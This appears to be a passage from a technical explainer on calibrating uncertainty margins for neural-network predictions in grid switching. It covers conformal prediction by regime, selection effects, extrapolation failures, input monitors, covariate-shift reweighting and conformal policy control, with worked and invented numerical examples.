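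The demand requires such a wide margin because "every group" includes groups nobody would think of, such as one containing only the cases the network predicts worst. Engineers can use a much narrower margin if they name the groups in advance.

### Calibrating by operating regime

The most direct remedy is to run the procedure separately for each regime, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. In the storm example, this gives a threshold of about 2.0 for the calm hours and about 5.9 for the stormy hours. A prediction of 88% then has a range of about 80% to 96% on a calm afternoon and 65% to 111% on a stormy one. The pooled threshold would have given 78% to 98% on both, hiding a serious risk of overload during the storm.

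Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that setting a separate margin for each regime gives at least 95% coverage within each one, as long as the engineers define the regimes without looking at the held-out data. Each regime then needs its own held-out cases, and the company has only three for afternoons with the neighbouring line out. Using the largest of three scores as the margin guarantees only 75% coverage, and no finite range built this way from three cases can guarantee 95%. Showing the operator this limit is more useful than showing a 95% range calibrated on ordinary afternoons.

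Regimes can also overlap, since an afternoon can be both windy and in maintenance season. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group that contains today's case, with a small correction to the rank, and use the largest. If the windy afternoons give 2.9 and the maintenance afternoons give 3.4, the range uses 3.4. This works well if the list of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. If the list is too complex, the ranges become as wide as in the crude method.

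A better score can even out coverage without splitting the data into groups. If the ensemble's standard deviation σ had tripled in storms, the calm and stormy scores would have had the same distribution, and one threshold would have given 95% coverage in both. Dividing by σ helps to the extent that σ tracks the actual errors. It fails when all five networks make the same mistake in conditions missing from their training data, because σ stays small there.

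Another option is to give more weight to held-out cases that resemble today's when setting the threshold. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) analyses both approaches together and proposes a way to choose the candidate method with the most even coverage. This kind of selection is new, and *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) notes that earlier work on choosing between conformal methods mainly aimed for narrow ranges.

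*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) instead changes the target so that situations with high miss rates count for more than they do in a plain average. One such measure is the root mean square of the miss rate, which is 5% if every situation has a 5% miss rate, but 15.8% if a tenth of the cases have a 50% miss rate and the rest have none. None of this work overturns the impossibility result, and Braun and colleagues say the field still lacks a standard way to compare methods on conditional coverage.

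### The proposals that operators act on

A margin with perfect average coverage can still fail on the proposals that get carried out, because neither the controller nor the operator picks them at random.

A range that contains the true loading for 95% of candidate switches can miss it more often for the switch the controller proposes, because the controller picks the lowest predicted loading, which is probably an underestimate. Suppose 20 candidate switches would all bring the line's loading to 92%, and the network's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. A range of ±7.8 points around each prediction contains the true loading for 95% of candidates. The proposed switch's range contains 92% only if none of the 20 predictions is more than 7.8 points too low, and the probability of that is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%.

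Coverage can be lower among the proposals an operator approves than among all proposals. Suppose that, out of 1,000 proposals, the ranges have full coverage on 900 and 50% coverage on the other 100, where a line is out and the network underestimates the loading. Suppose also that the whole range lies below the limit for 100 of the 900 ordinary proposals and for all 100 of the others. If the operator approves exactly these 200 proposals, 50 of them have a range that misses. Coverage is then 95% over all proposals but 75% over the approved ones. In general, if the overall miss rate is 5% and the operator approves a tenth of proposals, up to half of the approved ranges can miss.

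The effect also appears in real data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the stated miss rate was 1%. Of the prediction sets that contained only the label "active", and so made a compound look promising, more than 30% were wrong.

Jin and Ren fix this by calibrating only on held-out cases that the same rule would have selected if they had been in the new case's place. These cases remain comparable with the selected proposal, so the counting argument works again. Suppose an operator approves a proposal if the prediction plus two stated standard deviations is below 100%, and today's proposal passes at 95.9%. If 25 of the 99 held-out cases also pass, the rank is 26 × 0.95, rounded up to 25, so *q* is the largest of those 25 scores. If *q* is 3.4, the range becomes 74.6% to 101.4%, and the proposal no longer looks safe.

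An operator who then rejects every proposal whose new range crosses the limit makes a second selection that the calibration did not include. To keep the guarantee, the engineers have to build the whole procedure into the selection rule. Jin and Ren's method can handle complicated rules, including ones based on a preliminary conformal range, provided that the order of the held-out cases does not affect what the rule selects. They tested it on drug discovery and health-risk prediction.

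Other researchers control the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose ranges miss. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cases where someone acts only on informative ranges, such as narrow ones. The paper derives the best selection policy when the true probabilities are known, though in practice engineers have only estimates. This approach suits a planner who reviews a large batch of proposals at once, but it gives little protection to an operator who judges them one at a time. Jin and Ren show that for a single case, the false coverage rate is the probability that the case is both selected and missed, which any ordinary 95% range already keeps below 5%.

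Control rooms also receive proposals in sequence, and an operator may become stricter after a bad switch. The operator's rule then depends on the order of past cases, and Jin and Ren's guarantee does not cover such rules. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) develops a method for them based on permutation tests. Software must still be able to replay the rule on past cases, which it can't do with an operator's unwritten judgement.

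## Testing the estimates outside the training conditions

A calibrated margin is reliable only to the extent that today's case resembles the held-out cases. Most afternoons resemble earlier ones, but the resemblance weakens when a neighbouring line is out or a heatwave breaks the local record. The operator then has more reason than usual to ask how far off the 88% could be. The margin often widens as conditions become unfamiliar, but usually by too little, and sometimes it hardly widens at all.

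### Why networks extrapolate with confidence

A network built from rectified linear units, as many are, divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that, when such a network sorts inputs into classes, its confidence in one class generally approaches 100% as an input moves ever farther from the training data in one direction. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit.

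Suppose the leading class gains one point on its only rival for each unit of distance. The network's confidence then rises from 73% at a distance of 1 to 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10, even though there is less evidence to support it. Rescaling the scores, a common fix for overconfidence, only moves this effect farther out. If engineers halve every score, the network reaches 99.3% at a distance of 10 instead of 5.

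The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but photographs and line flows are bounded. Hein and colleagues also tried a practical remedy on images, adding noise images to the training data and penalising the network for being confident about them. This lowered its confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of image. A grid company would find it harder to choose suitable noise, because random numbers in place of measurements look nothing like an afternoon with one line out, when nearly every measurement is normal.

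Networks that predict a quantity also extrapolate in a straight line outside their training data. Suppose the records cover afternoons of up to 30 °C, and five networks all predict a loading of 88% at 30 °C. Above that, their predictions rise by 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 points per degree. These slopes are similar because all five networks learned from the same warm afternoons. At 38 °C the predictions average 96.8%, with a spread of 0.5 points. If air conditioning makes demand climb faster in extreme heat and the true loading is 106%, the ensemble is wrong by 18 times its spread. The spread reflects the networks' disagreement about the slope, so it misses the error from their shared assumption that the slope is constant.

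### When Bayesian averaging does worse than one network

Averaging predictions over many plausible weight settings can make them worse outside the training conditions, even though it should help there because settings that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested image classifiers on degraded photographs, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest available approximation to the exact posterior. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, against 69% for a single ordinary network, although it was over 5 percentage points better on clean ones. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks also beat the Bayesian average on most kinds of damage.

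The cause is easiest to see in images of handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are always black and so have the value zero. A weight that multiplies zero has no effect on any training prediction, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes this weight to zero. When a corner pixel lights up in a damaged image, the pixel has no effect on the ordinary network, but each sample from the posterior multiplies its value by a different random number. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation, such as two measurements that are always equal.

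Suppose a breaker, coded 0 for closed and 1 for open, stayed closed in every record. When it opens, ordinary networks ignore it and still predict 88%, and an ensemble of them shows no extra spread. Ignoring the input is right for a damaged pixel, which carries no information, but could be badly wrong for an open breaker. The Bayesian network does widen its margin, but the extra width depends on the prior for that one weight, which nobody chose with breakers in mind.

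Izmailov and colleagues later proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data never varied. This improves accuracy on damaged images, but it would also make a Bayesian network ignore the breaker. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) instead made the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty grows far from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates under shift, on synthetic and real data. To train the method, they imitate changed conditions by drawing small samples from the original records. These samples can change how often storms occur, but they cannot include an open breaker if the records have none.

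### Which methods hold up

Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, compared five methods on a problem with a known answer. The models had to learn one of the approximate turbulence formulas that engineers use to simulate fluid flow, which computes three coefficients from two inputs. They trained each method on the whole input range, then on only one of two parts of it, and measured the errors on a grid of 490,000 points. Miscalibration is the area between stated and actual coverage, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is about the worst possible.

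| Method | Error, trained on whole range (× 10⁻⁴) | Error, trained on one part | Error, trained on the other part | Miscalibration, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 40 | 4.6 | 376 | 414 | 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5 | 427 | 589 | 0.14, 0.49, 0.44 |
| Variational inference | 8.8 | 281 | 823 | 0.13, 0.11, 0.13 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.2 | 177 | 276 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.29 |
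| Approximate Gaussian process | 16.8 | 205 | 590 | 0.34, 0.29, 0.14 |

Every method's error grew at least twelvefold when part of the range was missing from the training data. Dropout was the worst calibrated, with tiny margins around some badly wrong predictions. Grogan and colleagues switched off only 0.1% of the units, which may be why the margins were small. The exact Gaussian process was the most accurate, but its uncertainty rose with distance from the data, even though the largest error in one test was not at the farthest point. Disagreement among the ensemble's members matched the errors in that test better, but the ensemble was still overconfident in parts of the unseen region, including at the edge of the training data. The team judged ensembles the best method overall.

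*DADEE* (Ataei and Dhiman, 2024) found that some methods do well inside the training range and others do well outside it. The training data came from a noisy curve with a gap in the middle, and the test also covered the gap and a short stretch beyond each end. The table gives the calibration error, which is the typical difference between stated and actual frequencies.

| Method | Inside the training range | Outside it |
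|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five, spread only | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Network trained to predict the errors | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Anchored ensemble plus error network (DADEE) | 0.07 | 0.08 |

An anchored ensemble pulls each member's weights towards its own random starting values, so members differ more where there are no data. The spread between members, used alone, estimated uncertainty poorly inside the training range, where most of the error was noise. The test outside that range was mild, since no test point was more than 0.75 units beyond it on a curve six units long.

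Ataei and Dhiman then used the estimates to steer a simulated wheeled robot around a couch. The controller kept a safety margin proportional to the estimated uncertainty, as Google's cooling controller did. When it ignored uncertainty, it failed on 24.2% of the steps at which a safety limit was restricting it. When it had to be 90% sure of each step, it failed on 3.7% with dropout, 0.9% with the error network, 0.4% with the anchored ensemble and 0.3% with the combination. At two less strict settings, the anchored ensemble did slightly better than the combination. The robot results are therefore much stronger evidence for using an uncertainty estimate than for choosing the combination.

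### A fusion controller on a new machine

The most detailed recent test comes from fusion research on tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. A vertically stretched plasma can drift up or down towards the wall, and the control system needs an estimate of how fast the drift would grow. At a growth rate of 100 per second, a small displacement becomes 2.7 times larger every hundredth of a second. The physics program that calculates this rate takes about three minutes per case, but a controller has only tens of milliseconds.

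In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce the program's answer in 35 milliseconds. They used 10,162 plasma states recorded on Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, and 8,734 simulated scenarios for SPARC, a new machine from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which funded the work. They trained an ensemble of five networks and calculated ranges from the spread of its predictions, using the wider t multiplier, but did not recalibrate the ranges on held-out data.

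| Test cases | Coverage of 90% ranges | Coverage of 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod, the familiar machine | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC, the new machine | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, extreme region | 81.4% | 88.7% |

The ranges widened, but not enough, in the extreme region, where the plasma is very elongated or its pressure is high relative to the magnetic field. The 95% ranges missed 11.3% of the time there, more than twice the stated 5%. The smaller gap between the two machines could be chance, because the C-Mod test cases came from only 47 plasma pulses and the SPARC ones from 63 scenarios, and ranges for cases from the same pulse tend to be right or wrong together. The miss rate in the extreme region may also be higher for unfamiliar cases. The simulated library used for training reached the same high elongations, so the network had probably seen some similar cases.

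The spread was good at ranking cases by error. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases with the lowest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the highest. Spread also rose with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a version on C-Mod data alone. They tested it on SPARC cases whose basic measurements overlapped C-Mod's, and flagged any case whose spread was more than twice the average on validation data.

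| Result on the overlapping SPARC cases | Trained on C-Mod only | Trained on both machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (per second) | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| Average spread (per second) | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Share of cases flagged | 67% | 12% |

The spread grew by about the right amount on average. If errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 18.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23, close to the average spread of 24.3. But a third of the cases from a machine the network had not been trained on were not flagged. The absence of a flag therefore did not show that a case was familiar, even if many of the predictions were usable.

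Kumar and colleagues also tested the network as an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second. It missed 2.2% of the fast-growing cases on C-Mod and 5.8% on SPARC. Most of the misses had a raised spread, but 11% of the SPARC misses did not, which is about six in every 1,000 fast-growing SPARC cases. They conclude that the network cannot be the only safety barrier. They suggest using its answer directly when the spread is below 1.5 times the usual level, watching more closely up to 2.5 times, and above that acting conservatively or consulting an independent monitor. An older, simpler model runs in about a millisecond, but it underestimates growth in the most unstable plasmas, so it is a poor check on the network in the cases where one is needed.

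The "true" values in this study came from the physics program, and the SPARC cases were simulated. The miss rates therefore do not account for any error in the program itself.

### Monitoring the inputs separately

Engineers can also build a monitor that compares current inputs directly with the training data, without using the network's uncertainty estimates. The simplest version checks whether each measurement lies within its past range, but this misses unusual combinations. Suppose the flows on two parallel lines have a correlation of 0.95, and one is now 1.5 standard deviations above its average while the other is 1.5 below. Each flow is ordinary on its own, but the two were never this far apart in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, is 9.5 in this case. It would be only 1.5 if both flows were 1.5 standard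 deviations above average.

That distance is measured from the centre of the data, where there may be no training cases. If the records come only from midsummer and midwinter, a spring day is rated the most familiar. *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023) describes a measure, developed with Idaho National Laboratory, that uses the distance from the nearest training case instead. A prediction has a reliability of 1 at a training case, and reliability falls exponentially with distance. For each input, the engineer sets the distance at which reliability has fallen to 20%. If that distance is 10 megawatts, reliability reaches 50% at about 4.3 megawatts.

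They tested the measure on a network that estimated the peak fuel temperature in a simulated nuclear reactor as a coolant pump slowed down. They deliberately made the network inaccurate so that the monitor would have errors to detect, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10 °C. The monitor accepted estimates with a reliability above 0.5.

| Simulated accidents | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
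|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 13,825 | 931 | 635 | 4,084 |
| More severe, absent from the training data | 6,865 | 3,783 | 400 | 3,487 |

Among the severe accidents, the monitor stopped about 90% of the wrong predictions but also rejected 36% of the correct ones. A monitor based on distance from the training data cannot distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones made far from that data. The test used only three quantities. With hundreds of grid measurements, nearly every afternoon is far from every other in some respect, so the engineer has to decide which differences matter.

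Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, used model uncertainty as the monitor for the same reactor. They first set the limit so that 99% of the training cases fell below it. With a simple network and a simple set of accidents, the monitor scored at least 95% on all four of their accuracy measures. But with a more complex network and harder accidents, about a quarter of the predictions it accepted from an ensemble had errors larger than permitted.

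Wang and colleagues then searched for better limits, weighting each accepted bad prediction three times as heavily as each rejected good one. The best uncertainty limit was far above any value seen in training. With that limit, the ensemble accepted only 3 bad predictions and rejected 86 good ones, out of more than 11,000. That result is too optimistic as a forecast, because they chose and scored the limits on the same 14 simulated accidents. They also loosened the permitted error to 1.5 °C because the monitor separated good predictions from bad ones best at that value. In a control room, the permitted error should be based on the headroom on the line.

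### Familiar inputs, changed physics

None of these monitors can detect a change in the grid that leaves the network's inputs the same. Suppose the inputs are weather, demand and breaker positions, and a company replaces a transformer. Today's inputs match hundreds of past afternoons, but the same switch now brings the line to 97%. The network still predicts 88%, the ensemble's members still agree, and the distance to the nearest training case is still small. No calculation that uses only the inputs can tell this afternoon from an ordinary one. Someone who falsifies a measurement can also evade these monitors by choosing a value similar to those in the training data.

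The change does show up in the measured outcomes. If the 95% ranges are valid and the errors are independent, three misses in a row should happen about once in 8,000 sets of three. A physics simulator helps only if its model includes the new transformer, so a company should suspend the network's margin after any change of equipment until new outcomes have come in.

### Reweighting the held-out cases

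If only the mix of conditions has changed, engineers can correct a conformal margin without collecting new outcomes. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) gives the usual definition of this situation, called covariate shift, in which the inputs have a new distribution but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Engineers weight each held-out case by how common its conditions are now, divided by how common they were in the records. They then set the margin to cover 95% of the total weight instead of 95% of the cases. The method includes today's case in the total and treats its unknown score as infinitely large.

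Suppose a company has 990 held-out cases, 900 calm and 90 stormy, and expects half of the coming season to be stormy. Each calm case gets a weight of 0.5/0.909 = 0.55 and each stormy case 0.5/0.0909 = 5.5. The ordinary method sets the threshold so that 48 scores lie above it. If today is stormy and the highest scores all come from storms, the reweighted method leaves only eight scores above the threshold, which widens the range. If the weights are exact, the range again has at least 95% coverage, averaged over the new season.

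The method depends on overlap between the old conditions and the new ones. The 95% range is finite only if today's case has at most 5% of the total weight. With 99 held-out cases in the same proportions, a stormy afternoon would have 5.3%, so the range would be infinite. Suppose instead that there are 999 held-out cases, including three line outages, and that half of all afternoons in the maintenance season have an outage. Today's outage would then have 14% of the weight, and the range would again be infinite. If the records contain no outages, computing the weight would require dividing by zero. An infinite range is correct in all these cases, because the held-out data contain too little evidence about conditions like today's.

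Engineers must estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it separates the two sets perfectly, they do not overlap, and no weighting will help.

Reweighting also fails if the physics has changed, and the change cannot be detected from the inputs. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) tested the same weights for a related purpose, bounding a model's average error under new conditions. The bounds held in a median of 70% of tests, against a target of 90%. The paper attributes the shortfall to data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes had shifted, a change that weights based on inputs cannot correct.

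### Holding out whole regimes

An ordinary held-out set gives no information about any of this, because a random split puts cases from the same storm, sometimes minutes apart, on both sides. Kumar and colleagues kept each plasma pulse entirely on one side of the split, which is better but still leaves every type of plasma in the training data. Their comparison with and without SPARC data is closer to the test that a grid company needs:

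1. List the operating regimes before looking at any errors. Storms, extreme heat and an outage on a neighbouring line are obvious ones for the switching proposal.
2. Remove one regime completely from the training and calibration data, then train the ensemble and set its margin on the rest.
3. Predict the cases in the missing regime. Record the coverage, the average error, the average spread and the share of cases that raise a flag.
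4. Put the regime back and repeat with the next one.
5. Choose the flag threshold from the results, and test it on a regime that played no part in the choice.

With three regimes and five networks, this takes 15 training runs in addition to the final ensemble. Where records are too few, as with the three outage afternoons, a simulator can supply the cases, and the results are then only as good as the simulator. Invented results for the switching example could look like this, with a flag when the spread exceeds 1.5 times its ordinary level:

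| Regime left out of training | Cases | Coverage of 95% ranges | Average error (points) | Average spread (points) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary held-out cases) | 400 | 95% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5% |
| Storms | 120 | 88% | 7.2 | 5.0 | 45% |
| Neighbouring line out (simulated) | 200 | 81% | 11.5 | 7.0 | 78% |
| Above 30 °C | 60 | 67% | 9.0 | 3.6 | 7% |

The outage produces the largest errors, but the heat is more dangerous because its errors are more than twice the ordinary size while the spread barely changes. The operator would see a normal-looking margin that misses a third of the time. With so few cases, the coverage could be anywhere from about 54% to 78%, but the margin has failed even at the top of that range. Pooling all 780 cases in the table would give 88% coverage, which makes the failure look like a minor calibration problem.

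Measuring errors by regime can also show where to collect more data. In the tokamak study, the average error was 4.2 per second in the calmest type of plasma and 6.8 in the highest-performing type. It was 7.4 for a magnetic shape called double null, which made up only 13% of the training cases. Kumar and colleagues recommend running the physics program on more cases of that kind instead of enlarging the training set evenly.

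To set the threshold, engineers compare the number of loadings that fell outside their ranges without a flag with the number of needless flags on ranges that were right. In the three left-out regimes, 72 loadings fell outside their ranges and 308 fell inside. The table gives the count of each error and two weighted totals, one weighting an unflagged miss three times as heavily as a needless flag and the other ten times.

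| Flag when spread exceeds | Misses without a flag | Needless flags | Cost at 3 to 1 | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × ordinary | 16 | 236 | 284 | 396 |
| 1.5 × ordinary | 26 | 168 | 246 | 428 |
| 2.0 × ordinary | 42 | 75 | 201 | 495 |

The best of the three thresholds is 2.0 at a ratio of three to one and 1.2 at ten to one. Most of the misses in the heat go unflagged at any reasonable threshold, because the ensemble members agree there. Flagging every proposal above 30 °C would catch all the misses in the heat.

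The final ensemble should train on every regime, so the operator will use a slightly better network than the one tested. This makes the test results pessimistic for storms and outages. For conditions that nobody has recorded or thought to list, the results are the best available guide to how badly the margin could fail, provided those conditions are no more unusual than the ones the engineers left out of training.

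## Keeping the guarantee while the controller acts

The tests so far apply to one proposal at a time. A controller in closed loop acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situations it meets next. A margin that is valid for one proposal can therefore fail over a whole run, because errors have hundreds of chances to occur and a new controller can steer the grid into conditions that the calibration data do not contain.

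### From one proposal to a whole day

Suppose the display predicts the loading of the most loaded line every five minutes, each time with a valid 95% range. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 ranges in a row all contain the true loading is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The display produces 288 ranges a day, and on average about 14 don't contain the true loading.

The average of 14 misses a day holds however the errors are related, but the number of days with a miss depends on how they are related. If one weather front makes all of a day's ranges miss together, 95% of days could pass without a miss, whereas scattered misses would affect almost every day. Both cases satisfy the 95% guarantee for each range.

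The crudest way to cover the whole day is to split the allowed chance of a miss evenly across its 288 ranges. If the chance of any miss in a day is to be 5%, each range is allowed about 0.017%. The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so this works even if the errors are related. But split conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 held-out cases to give a finite range with a miss rate of α, which here is 5,759. If each time of day gets its own threshold, the company needs 5,759 past days, or nearly 16 years. Pooling all times of day would supply that many cases in 20 days, but cases from the same day resemble each other, so the counting argument behind the guarantee would no longer apply.

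### Calibrating on each day's largest error

Treating the day as the unit takes far less data. For each past day, engineers compute all 288 scores (the error divided by the stated standard deviation) and keep only the largest. With 99 past days, they take the 95th smallest of these daily maxima as the threshold. A new day's largest score has at least a 95% chance of falling below the threshold, in which case the other 287 scores do too. Nineteen days are enough for a finite range, although a threshold from so few days can be far too high or too low.

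Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues use this kind of score in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) for a car that must avoid a pedestrian. The score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during a run. The planner adds the calibrated margin to the distance the car must keep from every predicted position, and this one margin covers the whole run.

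The width of the range depends on how the errors are related. For the prediction of 88%, the standard deviation is 3.95 points and the errors follow a bell curve. If all the errors on a given day are the same, the threshold is 1.96 and the range is about 80% to 96%, as for a single proposal. If they are independent, the threshold is about 3.75 and the range is 73% to 103%. Real days fall in between, and a threshold of 2.9 would give 76.5% to 99.5%. Splitting the allowance always gives the widest of these ranges, because it ignores any tendency of the errors to move together.

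The hardest hour sets the width of the range for the whole day. If the evening's errors are three times the morning's and the stated standard deviation does not reflect this, the morning range will be about three times too wide. On the 5% of days that fail, any number of hours can miss.

### How a new controller can invalidate its own margin

Calibrating on whole days still requires the new day to resemble the old ones. A new controller can break that condition even if the weather, demand and equipment stay the same.

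Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues give a small example in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). A system has a position *x* and is safe as long as *x* is at least 0. The engineers' model predicts that a control input *u* raises *x* at a rate of *u*. In reality *x* changes at a rate of −(1 + *x*)*u*, so a positive input lowers it. The old controller always applies *u* = −0.3, which raises *x*, and every run is safe. The engineers measure the model's largest error on each run, and in 90% of the runs it is below 1.34.

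They then build a new controller that adds a margin of 1.34. According to the model, the controller must push *x* upwards hard enough to overcome an error of that size, so it applies a strongly positive input. That input drives *x* down instead, and every run crosses the safety boundary. The model's error now exceeds 1.34 in every run, so the margin's coverage falls from 90% to zero.

The example is extreme because the model gets the direction of an action wrong, but the same circular dependence arises in general. The margin affects what the controller does, the controller's actions affect how large the errors are, and the errors determine the margin. On a power grid, a narrow margin lets the controller run lines closer to their limits. If the model's training data included few heavily loaded lines, its predictions for them will be worse, and the margin will be too narrow because the controller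 relied on it.

### Adjusting the margin after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple response in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It treats the miss rate α as a dial. After each outcome, the software applies the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(0.05 − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the true loading fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the size of the step. A lower α gives a wider range. With η = 0.005, each hit raises α by 0.00025 and each miss lowers it by 0.00475, so 19 hits cancel one miss. If misses become more frequent than one in twenty, the range widens until they stop.

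The method needs no assumption about how the cases arise, so it covers shifts that the controller causes. After *T* steps, the difference between the actual miss rate and 5% is at most (0.95 + η)/(η*T*), if α starts at 0.05. With η = 0.005 and five-minute steps, this bound is 0.2 percentage points over a year and 2.2 over 30 days, but 66 over a single day, which is too loose to be useful.

The average also does not determine when the misses happen. If a storm arrives and every range starts to miss, the software, starting from α = 0.05, needs 11 misses in a row before α falls below zero and the range becomes infinite. At five-minute intervals that takes almost an hour, by which time the storm may be over. A step ten times as large would need only two misses, but the range would then jump around on ordinary days.

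On a grid, the company also learns the outcome only of switches that someone carries out. If the operator rejects a proposal, nobody can measure the loading it would have produced, and the dial doesn't move. The long-run average then applies only to approved proposals. The method is still good for noticing slow drift, but an operator should not read its 95% as a statement about the next half hour.

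### Limiting how far a new controller may depart

An alternative is to leave the margin alone and restrict the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old policy that the company trusts and a record of that policy's actions and their results. The company also has an untested new policy trained for better performance. The company does not know how the grid will respond to the new policy, but it can compute exactly how often each policy would choose each action.

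That makes it possible to estimate the new policy's risk from old data, by giving more weight to cases in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do often. It would be tempting to do this for many compromise policies and pick the boldest that looks safe. But the pick would favour policies whose risk the data understate by chance, just as a controller that picks the lowest predicted loading favours underestimates. Conformal Policy Control builds the choice into the calibration:

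1. Choose a tolerated risk α, such as a 5% chance that a switch leads to an overload.
2. Set a cap β. For each action, take the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the old policy's probability, then rescale the results to add up to one.
3. Weight each recorded case by the capped policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. Add one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst outcome.
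4. Start with a β so small that the capped policy equals the old one, and raise it in steps. Stop when the weighted share of overloads exceeds α, and use the last β that passed.

In an invented example with one kind of afternoon and three possible switches, A, B and C, the old policy chooses A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. The new policy chooses A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. The record covers 200 afternoons under the old policy: 140 with A, 50 with B and 10 with C. One overload followed A, one followed B and two followed C.

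| Cap β | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Estimated risk of overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as old policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 7.2% |
| 12 or more (same as new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 17.6% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the company would use β = 0.5. At that cap, each past A counts as 0.57 of a case and each past B or C as two. The four overloads then have a total weight of 6.57, and the imaginary case adds 2. Dividing 8.57 by the total weight of 202 gives 4.2%.

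If the old policy never chose C, the capped policy would never choose it either, whatever the cap. The method can improve how a controller combines familiar actions, but operators can't use it to approve a switch that nobody has tried.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk of the chosen policy is at most α + (1 − α)ε when outcomes are either good or bad and the tolerance α is at most 50%. Here ε measures the average relative change in the chosen β when one recorded case is swapped for another. With an ε of 0.02, a 5% tolerance would give a guarantee of 6.9%. The choice in the example is much less stable, since β would have doubled to 1 without the single overload after B. A real application would need more records and a finer grid of caps.

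The method was tested on computational tasks rather than physical systems. In the first, software chose which cases to label from three datasets, with a limit on how often it picked forbidden ones. The violation rate stayed at the 20% target, and in some runs the predictions were more accurate than without the limit. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on protein design. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. With it, the violation rate followed the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than having no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In the third, a standard optimiser exceeded a 40% violation limit at all three settings tried, while the version with the limit enforced stayed well below 40%.

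These tolerances are far looser than any grid operator would accept. The proof also assumes exact weights, while the software approximates them. Most important for a control room, the method assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and only the choice of action changes. But in closed loop, today's switching changes tomorrow's situation. Engineers could treat a whole day as one action, but the probability ratios of the individual choices multiply. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the ratio for the day is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and a few recorded days would dominate the estimate.

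### Updating the controller in small steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues account for the change in situations by calculating how much a change of policy could enlarge the errors and adding that amount to the margin before the new policy runs. Their 2025 paper applies this method to vehicles that move among people or other vehicles. Their 2026 paper applies it to safety filters, which alter a controller's action whenever it would cross a safety boundary.

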